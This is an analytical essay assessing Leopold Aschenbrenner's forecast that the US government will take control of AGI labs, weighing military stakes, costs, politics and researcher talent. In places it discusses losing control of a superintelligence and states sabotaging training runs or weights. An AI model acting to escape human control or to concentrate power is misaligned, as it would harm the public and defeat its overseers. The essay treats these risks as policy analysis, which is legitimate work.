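# The forecast that governments will nationalize AGI development

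## What the forecast claims and where it came from

Some people forecast that governments, especially the US government, will take over the companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) once AI becomes decisive for national security. The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in June 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build AGI.

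The companies in question are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. To train a model, a lab runs vast amounts of text and other data through it on many thousands of specialized chips, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers become useful. These numbers, called the model weights, are in effect the finished product, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it again.

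Several labs openly aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. A state might want some control over either for several reasons. A model that finds security holes in software is useful to an army and its enemies. A rival state could steal the model's weights. And for now, an unelected chief executive decides who may use the model and for what. Aschenbrenner's argument for expecting a government takeover builds on these worries.

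### The Project

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than its human supervisors, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, reports that, by his own account, his views on nationalizing AGI came up in the exit discussions, along with a memo he had sent to the board about poor security. The forecast is the subject of *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the 165-page essay he published in June 2024.

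In his scenario, models make a couple more leaps as large as those of 2023, and scientists, executives and officials slowly come to agree that AGI is close. Along the way, the first frightening demonstrations take place, perhaps of a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs may add to the alarm. People in the Pentagon and Congress begin to ask whether the country needs an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Once the government acts, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies forms. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location and works in a SCIF, the kind of sealed facility US officials use for secret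 intelligence.

The dates are his too, and their wording matters for anyone who wants to score them.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | When, in his notation |
|---|---|
| The mood in Washington becomes somber | "around 26/27 or so" |
| A government AGI project is under way | "by late 26/27/28"; in the chapter's opening summary, "by 27/28" |
| AI systems rapidly improve AI research itself (the "intelligence explosion") | under way "by 28/29" |
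| Superintelligence exists | "by 2030" |

"Late 26/27/28" is a loose date. On a generous reading, it runs from the last months of 2026 to the end of 2028, so in December 2026 the window has only just opened. On 21 May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. It rightly called its political verdict provisional because some deadlines had not yet passed.

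The forecast is even harder to score early because Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and clumsily. His precedents are the Covid pandemic, when American officials did little until March 2020 and then shut the country down within weeks, and the atomic bomb, where more than two years passed between Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 and the start of a full-scale effort in December 1941. If governments behave this way, a quiet 2025 or 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast, and it isn't evidence for it, since a forecast that nothing will happen would also predict those quiet years. The forecast can be tested on the somber mood, which was due around now, and then on whatever exists at the end of 2028.

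*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner has since told investors in his hedge fund, in a letter of 24 November, to expect superintelligence in 2028, two years earlier than his essay predicted. If the government project still comes before superintelligence, as it does in the essay, Washington would have about two years to act. The essay also allows for a worse sequence, in which officials understand what is happening only in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner calls the timing a "free variable" and treats only the government takeover as settled.

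Aschenbrenner writes that the project need not look like literal nationalization, with lab researchers employed by the military, though it might. He thinks the labs will more likely have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Through defense contracts or something similar, the big cloud-computing companies, the labs and the government would set up a joint venture that is "functionally a project of the national security state". Labs would agree to join much as they agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. In a footnote, he notes that this arrangement would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but the US government never lets one possess an assembled weapon.

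That qualification makes the forecast more plausible but harder to test. Boeing has private shareholders, chooses its own managers and sells airliners to whomever it likes. If a Boeing-like relationship is enough, a large enough set of Pentagon contracts might count as The Project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* marks Aschenbrenner down because "full nationalisation" had not happened, though he never committed himself to that outcome. It also gives him partial credit for a $200 million Defense Department contract with Anthropic and for Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centers, though neither put the government in charge of anything. Aschenbrenner's essay has the US government "at the helm" of a merged effort, so a fair test would require the government to lead such an effort, which is more than ordinary procurement but need not involve expropriation.

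The forecast is also conditional. Aschenbrenner says the outcome follows if he and his colleagues are right about what they are building, and that the federal government would of course step in if a lab developed literal superintelligence tomorrow. A reader can accept that and still doubt that such a system will exist by 2028. If AI progress stalled, the dated forecast would fail without the conditional claim having been tested.

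### Three outcomes under one name

Much of the disagreement about whether nationalization is coming, or has already begun, comes from people using the word differently. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, June 2026) observes that the term can hide as much as it clarifies, and that the precise questions are who has custody of the systems, who can authorize their release, who has access to them and who makes the final decisions. Three outcomes need separate names.

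*Ownership* is nationalization in the strict sense, where the state holds a controlling share of a lab or expropriates it. *Operational control* means that the state can override a lab's management on what the lab trains, releases or uses, regardless of who owns the shares. A *government project* is a single state-led effort to build AGI, which may run through contractors or a joint venture. Any of these can happen without the others.

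A state can own part or even most of an AI company without controlling it. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds (relayed in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% shareholder cannot dismiss a chief executive or stop a product launch, so even if every lab agreed, the state would gain income but very little control. If the funds instead held 51% of each company and only collected dividends, the companies would be nationalized under the strict definition, but there would be no sign of The Project.

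Examples of government control without ownership are easier to find. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried officials. The government took no stake in Anthropic and started no project of its own. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the government had no specific legal authority to block the release and that Anthropic could in theory have refused, though refusing would have worsened its relationship with an administration it was already at odds with. The newsletter's headline therefore slightly overstates what happened, because a request that a company can decline is pressure and becomes operational control only when refusal is no longer a real option. Still, a test of the forecast that looked only at who owns AI companies would have missed this episode.

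A government can also run its own AI program without taking over the private labs. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which set the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on AI-accelerated science. His executive order used the language of the Manhattan Project, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the structure was different, since the frontier labs stayed private and kept competing. The mission's stated purpose is science, not AGI, so it isn't a government project in the sense used here, but it shows that a president can announce something that sounds like a Manhattan Project without nationalizing any company.

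In terms of these definitions, Aschenbrenner forecasts a government project in which the government takes operational control of AGI development, whether or not it owns the labs. Buying a bankrupt lab would clearly be nationalization, but it would provide almost no support for his forecast.

### From talk to proposal to forecast

The idea is older than the essay. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) write that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. They also write that conversations with friends at OpenAI had drawn them into AI and national security as early as 2020. But Aschenbrenner says that when he raised The Project with friends in San Francisco, most had never considered the possibility, although most found it obvious once they had. Perhaps only a small circle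 had been discussing it.

A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, a LessWrong essay about the growth of state control through many separate policy tools, suggests one possible explanation for why people who thought hard about AGI said so little about the state. People working on AI alignment had long assumed that humanity would not be paying attention. That was reasonable while they expected a "fast takeoff", a jump to superhuman AI too quick for any government to react to, but several years of visible, steady progress give officials time to notice. This is one person's reconstruction of the community's thinking.

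The early public versions were mostly proposals. In 2023 Charles Jennings, the former head of an AI company that had worked with Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published an essay in Politico titled *There’s Only One Way To Control AI*, which Portside reposted. He proposed nationalizing AI, or at least its "key parts", meaning the most advanced models, which he compared to nuclear reactors. He argued that a pause would mainly benefit China, and that a free market in AI would be like President Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He also thought ordinary regulation could not keep up, and briefing members of Congress had left him pessimistic about their grasp of the subject. Under his plan, "the Truman option", a president would announce a national AI emergency plan within 100 days of taking office, take control of critical AI resources and place them under a new Humane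 AI Commission.

The precedent in this debate was the Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946. A reply in The Hill described its model as government ownership of infrastructure that private firms operate, and called the commission's record a warning against nationalization. Neither side was forecasting, and Jennings offered his imagined presidential announcement as a scenario to aim for, without estimating how likely it was. He wrote that the idea would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

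Aschenbrenner turned the proposal into a prediction. He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and in one subheading he calls the project inevitable but not certain to be good. The same chapter has a long section on why The Project is the only way, so readers understandably confuse the prediction with the proposal. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, accurately describes him as both calling for and expecting a new Manhattan Project. The two claims still need different evidence. Someone who thinks the government would handle AGI badly can consistently expect it to try, and Aschenbrenner himself says he generally has a strong preference for the private sector. He also had a financial stake in his view of the future. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), which summarized the essay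 for a general audience within weeks, noted that he was an AI investor. By that September the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) was describing him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI, on the same page as his statement about a government project "by 27/28".

The idea then spread to people who work on policy. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Gladstone's study followed in April 2025, after twelve months of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris focused mostly on how a project could work rather than whether one would happen. They discussed how to secure the data centers, whom to vet, and who should sit in the chain of command. They were more careful than Aschenbrenner about the prediction, writing that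 *if* the country launches a project, it will recognize the need abruptly and wish it had prepared. They also left open whether the government should nationalize labs outright or put them under contract.

The study's most alarming claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, relies on unnamed insiders and on passages its authors redacted, so outsiders can check only part of it. The study offers limited evidence for the forecast, reporting that many of its authors' contacts inside the labs had come to see AI as primarily a national security technology. These contacts were willing to talk to a firm that works on AI and national security, and they are unlikely to be typical of lab staff, let alone of the officials who would have to order a takeover.

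Writers have also continued to call for nationalization, for quite different reasons. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the state to take over the two companies if investors abandon them, so that their models serve democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants expropriation because he considers the companies dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. Such writing may eventually make politicians more willing to nationalize, but it is poor evidence that they are about to. Ackerman says he hopes to expand the American left's ambitions, which suggests he does not think they extend to expropriation yet.

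## The argument from military stakes, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner does not set out his case in numbered steps, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Advanced AI will be militarily decisive.
2. Officials will come to believe this in time to act on it.
3. Private companies cannot provide the security, chain of command and safety that such a technology needs.
4. The state has the means to take over.
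5. Officials will think a takeover better than contracts or regulation.

If all five premises are true, the government will very probably take operational control of AGI development. Aschenbrenner argues at length that AI will be decisive and that companies cannot handle it. He supports the claim about officials mostly with two historical comparisons, and he says little about how a takeover would work.

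### Would advanced AI decide wars?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons, not the internet. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war, and that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The main mechanism is faster research. Whoever has superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than a rival could adapt to them. OpenAI gives an example in a paper on international security. If AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, then before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines is first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life.

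*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for AI to provide a decisive military advantage, and faster research alone would not meet them. The leap in capability has to be very rapid, or rivals would build their own systems or interfere before the leader pulled away. The AI must also stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate.

The second condition is hard to meet. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. According to a summary of the episode, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they think very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods of vulnerability. But they also argue that armed forces take far longer to test a breakthrough and build it into their doctrine than engineers take to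 produce it. They add that a leader who tried to disarm a rival would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons while trusting the AI to work perfectly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and suggested that commercial development might spread its military uses too quickly for the first country to keep much of an advantage. But he was writing mainly about narrow applications and left other outcomes open.

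These are good objections to the idea that one country will dominate all others, but the forecast doesn't depend on such an extreme outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from "subnuclear dominance", which would not. Its examples of subnuclear dominance include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A government might well consider such a weapon too dangerous to leave to a company.

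### What officials would have to believe

Aschenbrenner's Covid comparison comes from his own experience. In late February 2020 he could see that infections were growing exponentially, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

His other comparison is with Leo Szilard, a physicist who realized early that an atomic bomb was possible. Other scientists mocked Szilard's appeals for secrecy. Even after Einstein sent the president a letter that Szilard had drafted, Enrico Fermi waited months to receive only $6,000 for his research (about $135,000 today). In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the responsible US committee ignored its report for months. In Aschenbrenner's account, experimental results eventually convinced most scientists that a bomb was possible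 and the government then followed them, as he expects it to do with AI.

Both cases show that a slow government can suddenly move, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do with private companies. During the pandemic the US government paid companies to develop and manufacture vaccines, but it did not take over Pfizer or Moderna. The physicists were asking the state for money, as with Fermi's $6,000, whereas the AI labs have investors and paying customers. A government that wants to run AGI development therefore has to displace somebody. Aschenbrenner also chose two cases in which officials eventually acted. To show how often an alarm among experts leads to drastic action, he would have to include the alarms that officials never acted on.

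The Pentagon already treats AI as urgent. Its AI Acceleration Strategy, quoted in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan 2026), describes AI integration as a race in which "speed wins". Under the strategy, officials are to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. But wanting more AI in the armed forces is different from believing that AGI will decide the balance of power. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the Defense Department's budget, and that the US and China are competing to adopt it rather than to outspend each other. In late 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

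Officials could also hold the belief when it is false. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who thought the contest for superintelligence was existential and would end within a few years could justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs. He considered the belief mistaken, partly because he thought language models could not reason. AI progress has made that objection outdated, but his political point is still right. Governments act on what they believe about a weapon, so the forecast could come true even if AI is not decisive.

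### The case against leaving it to companies

Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, and he considers this "in some sense" enough on its own to require a government project. He also objects to giving a chief executive or a nonprofit board command of what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon. He writes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

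On safety, he expects competition to push labs to race through the intelligence explosion even though they may need to give up some of their lead to fix problems. He imagines someone deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous warning signs, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

The security argument supports government help with security more than it supports government control of the labs. Intelligence agencies could vet a lab's staff and guard its data centers while its managers continued to decide what to train. A state project would have security problems too. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, that extreme security measures might deter talented researchers from joining, and that concentrating the work would make it more vulnerable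 to a single attack.

Aschenbrenner's point about command is stronger, because only operational control would let the state overrule a chief executive. But the labs would not have to merge, since a president could have a veto over each of several competing labs.

### Means and alternatives

Aschenbrenner sets aside the question of how a takeover would work, but the president has some tools that need no new law. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026, Knight First Amendment Institute) gives the example of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It is less clear whether the government could also pay for a project and keep the researchers it needs.

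The government might also act too late. Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that if private labs developed superintelligence, individual chief executives would have the power to overthrow the US government. In that case, a government that recognized the danger only at the end would no longer be able to take over the labs.

As for the alternatives, Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may suit a world in which AI develops slowly. But he argues that during an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week, and managing it would be more like fighting a war than pushing standards through a bureaucracy. That is a reasonable argument against slow rulemaking, but it does not rule out contracts, and he himself models The Project on a defense contractor. His last premise adds something only if officials want more power to direct the labs' work than they can get as customers.

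So far the Pentagon has preferred to buy from several labs at once. Sullivan reports that in mid-2025 it signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which protects it if any one of them fails. A merger would remove that protection. But suppliers can try to set terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a national security risk over the company's restrictions on military use. Less than a day later, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as it began operations in Iran. The military could evidently use the model without taking over the company, but the dispute gave officials a new reason to want more control.

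### From needing the government to expecting it to act

Aschenbrenner writes repeatedly that "we will need the government" to stop spies, command superintelligence or hold together an alliance of democracies. But people need many things from governments that they never get, so this need doesn't establish that the government will act. To support his forecast, he also has to show that officials will recognize the need and that those with the power to act will expect to do better by acting than by waiting.

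He uses the Covid and Szilard comparisons to argue that officials will recognize the military stakes, and he is confident that people in Washington will see superintelligence as he does once its importance is clear. He says much less about their incentives. A president who took over the labs would get the blame for whatever they did next and could no longer blame the companies.

Agreement about a need does not always lead to action. Kapoor and Narayanan saw no concrete federal action on transparency requirements, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people who disagree about how dangerous AI is have agreed on all three. They blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points. They think the same paralysis makes drastic measures tempting, because the executive can impose them alone and the companies bear most of the burden. If they are right, a president who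 feels he must act is more likely to impose controls on the labs than to launch a project that needs trillions of dollars from Congress.

### Multiplying the premises

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has a probability of 0.7, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so a reader can find each premise likely and still think that at least one is probably false. If each premise has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is about 0.59. For that probability to reach 0.9, each premise would need a probability of about 0.98.

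The condition "given that the ones before it are true" matters because the premises are not independent. Rapid AI progress would make several of them more likely at once, since it would frighten officials and make private security look inadequate and regulation look slow. For example, progress might be equally likely to be fast or slow, with each premise having a probability of 0.9 if it is fast and 0.5 if it is slow. Each premise would then have an overall probability of 0.7, but the probability that all five hold would be about 0.31 (the average of 0.59 and 0.03). That is nearly twice the 0.17 obtained by estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results.

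Dependence between the premises can also lower their combined probability. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could give a lab's chief executive the power to defy the state. If so, a government that acted late would be less able to take over as AI became more decisive.

Another reason not to read 0.17 as the probability of a takeover is that the calculation covers only one route to it. Officials might believe AI is decisive when it isn't. Dropping the premise that it really is decisive leaves four premises, which at 0.7 each give 0.24. Officials might also take over a lab for reasons unrelated to war, such as bankruptcy. The calculation is most useful for showing which premise a person doubts and how much confidence the word "inevitable" requires.

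### Unwise or unlikely?

Some of the strongest replies to Aschenbrenner come from people who also think the stakes may be enormous. Many of their arguments are about whether a government project would be a good idea. These arguments count against the forecast only if they are likely to persuade officials or if the consequences they describe would stop the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage a US project before it succeeded. A superintelligence would threaten China's survival if the Americans lost control of it, and would put China at their mercy if they kept control. China could use insiders to tamper with the model weights, hack the training process so that the finished model performed badly, or attack cooling systems and nearby power plants. As a last resort, it could strike the data centers themselves. Building them underground would take three to five times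 as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in it.

This mainly shows that The Project would be unwise. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as inescapably a matter of national security and think attempts to keep governments out of it will fail, so they accept much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. Fear of sabotage would make a project unlikely only if leaders took the threat seriously before they started. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for such sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and US cyberattacks on North Korea's. The threat did not stop any of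 the three governments from starting a program, and North Korea eventually built a bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether sabotage would keep working, because a well-funded state project might use so many AIs to fix its own software that hackers could no longer get in, leaving missile strikes as the only threat.

MAIM could even increase state control. China would have as much reason to sabotage a private lab on the verge of superintelligence as a government one, so Washington would have to restrain American companies and convince Beijing that it had done so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that countries would police themselves to avoid provoking an attack. A government that decides which models its companies may train has operational control over them, even if it never launches its own project.

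Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that the race these assumptions motivate would be self-defeating. Rivals would also know about the advantage, and might risk war to stop the leader. Losing control of an AI able to defeat any army would be catastrophic, and the sudden leap in capability that such an advantage requires would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the US did keep control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which could end American democracy.

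They model the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each of two states gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

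The payoffs are invented, and Katzke and Futerman give another example that comes out the other way. Suppose the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building one, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build it. Katzke and Futerman hope that states can avoid this by checking on each other's data centers, but they see political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Their argument therefore makes a race look unwise but not unlikely, unless the US and China come to trust each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are also hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A moratorium would prevent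 a government project, but it would also give the state a great deal of control, because governments would have to stop their own companies from building superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, bears more directly on whether a government takeover is likely. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so impressive new models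 do not refute their view. If AI changed military power this slowly, no single moment might ever force the government to act, and ordinary procurement would have decades to adjust.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that military effects will arrive slowly, though. As Sullivan notes, they treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics". Sullivan argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than businesses because they fear falling behind an enemy, because taxpayers and civilians bear the consequences of failures, and because secrecy limits outside scrutiny. He reports that the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with AI tools. Picking targets faster is far from superintelligence, and armies would presumably be more careful with anything that affects nuclear weapons. Hacking is a more serious problem for the view that AI's effects will arrive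 slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption, and hacking is one of the demonstrations that Aschenbrenner expects to frighten Washington.

"AI as Normal Technology" also does not assume that a government will leave a normal technology in private hands. It favors government investment in resilience, such as helping hospitals and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software. If a government instead tries to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, the paper expects the government's demands to grow as models improve and cheaper copies appear, until it is licensing new models and controlling what researchers may publish.

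## Objections from cost, politics and talent

Officials who want control of the frontier labs could still decide against a takeover because it would cost too much, anger too many powerful people or ruin the labs. The research group Convergence Analysis argued this in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and predicted that the US would instead tighten its control through many separate policy tools.

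Convergence thought the Manhattan Project was a poor model for an industry with tens of thousands of participants and more than $1 trillion in private funding. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion. Many nationalization scenarios would also require the state to own Nvidia, which was then worth $3 trillion and controlled 80% of the market for AI chips. Convergence found it more plausible that the government would take only the big companies' AI labs, but those companies had built their long-term plans around the labs' models. Convergence expected massive legal and political resistance. It also thought nationalization would require a huge ideological shift among American policymakers, who have generally trusted private competition since the 1980s.

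### What a lab would cost

The sums have grown since then. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives its market value after the first day of trading, along with those of other technology companies. The OpenAI figure below is the company's latest target for a private valuation, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The federal figures are the Congressional Budget Office's, from its *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) and The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

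| | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI, target valuation | 1.25 |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | 3.8 |
| Federal receipts, fiscal 2025 | 5.2 |
| Federal spending, October 2025 to August 2026 | 6.8 |
| Federal deficit, October 2025 to August 2026 | 2.0 |

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at these prices would cost $3 trillion, nearly 60% of federal revenue in fiscal 2025. The government ran a $2.0 trillion deficit in the first eleven months of fiscal 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates $2.0 Trillion Deficit for First 11 Months of FY 2026* (2026). Buying Anthropic alone would almost double that eleven-month deficit.

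A full buyout therefore looks unlikely, but the comparison exaggerates the obstacle. The government would receive shares for its money and could sell them later. It would need only a majority of the votes. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) argues that seizing just the shares that carry control might cost far less than the company's market value. The government could also take operational control without buying anything.

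Cost is a more serious problem if the government funds the project itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. Private investors now carry this risk. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its share offering and an accompanying private sale, and Congress did not have to appropriate any of it. A president who wants the US to stay ahead in AI does not have to fund that spending as long as investors expect to keep the profits.

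Convergence's point about integration now applies to some developers more than others. Google DeepMind is still part of a much larger company, and removing it would disrupt products throughout Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are separate companies, so the state could take over either one without breaking up a larger company, although their suppliers and investors include several of the big technology companies.

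### Politicians, donors and shareholders

Free-market norms have turned out to be weaker than Convergence expected. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes every form of AI nationalization, reports that the Trump administration took direct stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies within about a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel. The administration then used its rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Senior officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies. David Sacks, who has served as Trump's AI czar, has warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that he thinks is already under way. American officials evidently no longer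 consider state shareholding taboo. But an administration that is comfortable negotiating a minority stake in a company may still be unwilling to seize the company against its will.

The labs and their owners can also spend heavily on politics. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX trains its own AI models, spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to an ABC News headline, and later said he regretted it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it has backed political groups and expects to continue. The company also warned that its advocacy has drawn criticism from influential politicians and could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts. Lobbying probably works better against a bill that needs many votes in Congress than against a president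 who already dislikes the company and can act alone.

Fear of a market crash also makes the government less likely to seize an AI lab deliberately, though more likely to bail one out. If it seized one lab, investors would worry that it might seize the others, and their losses would spread to the chipmakers and cloud companies that depend on the labs' spending. Investors were already nervous about AI companies' spending, debt and regulation before Anthropic's offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). If a lab ran out of money, the risk of similar losses would push the government towards rescuing it, perhaps in return for shares.

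### Why take over a willing supplier?

The Pentagon's response to its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic suggests a cheaper way to deal with an uncooperative lab than nationalizing it. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported, and it promised its forces a range of suppliers. As long as several labs offer similar models and at least one accepts the military's terms, the government can get most of what it wants by switching suppliers.

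Switching suppliers works only while the labs have similar capabilities. Suppose one lab built a system that could disable a rival country's air defenses and refused to provide it, and no other lab could match it within a year. Switching would then leave the government without that capability. To get it, the government would have to help a more compliant lab catch up or force the leading lab to cooperate, and only forcing the lab would come close to a takeover.

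### Could the state seize a lab without breaking it?

The objection from talent is that the government can replace a lab's managers but cannot make its researchers do their best work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab, argues that this matters more in AI than in steelmaking. Training a leading model requires many judgments that nobody has written down, and a few researchers make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. They can change employers freely because California has no non-compete agreements, and many are already rich enough to leave on principle. Meta hired top researchers from other labs with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up when jhallard wrote in 2026.

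The essay follows a fictional conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic from a contract dispute to Anthropic's ruin. It is explicitly a thought experiment, not a prediction, and assumes that the government wins every legal fight. Real events have since tested some steps in the scenario.

In the first step of the scenario, officials use contract-priority powers to obtain an existing model on their own terms, but within three months competitors offer something better. Such compelled access is still conjecture. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but instead of forcing the company to supply its models, the president told federal agencies to stop using them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

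If officials demanded a lab's newest model and found that it refused some requests related to automated killing or domestic surveillance, rewriting the contract would not remove those refusals, because training put them into the model's weights. The government would then order the lab to train a different version. No such order is publicly known, and one would be hard to write because neither side could specify exactly how the new model should behave.

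Work would then slow down without officials noticing. Employees would stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, and the new version would take twice as long as usual. This is plausible to anyone who has worked for a resented boss, but it is pure conjecture until a lab receives such an order.

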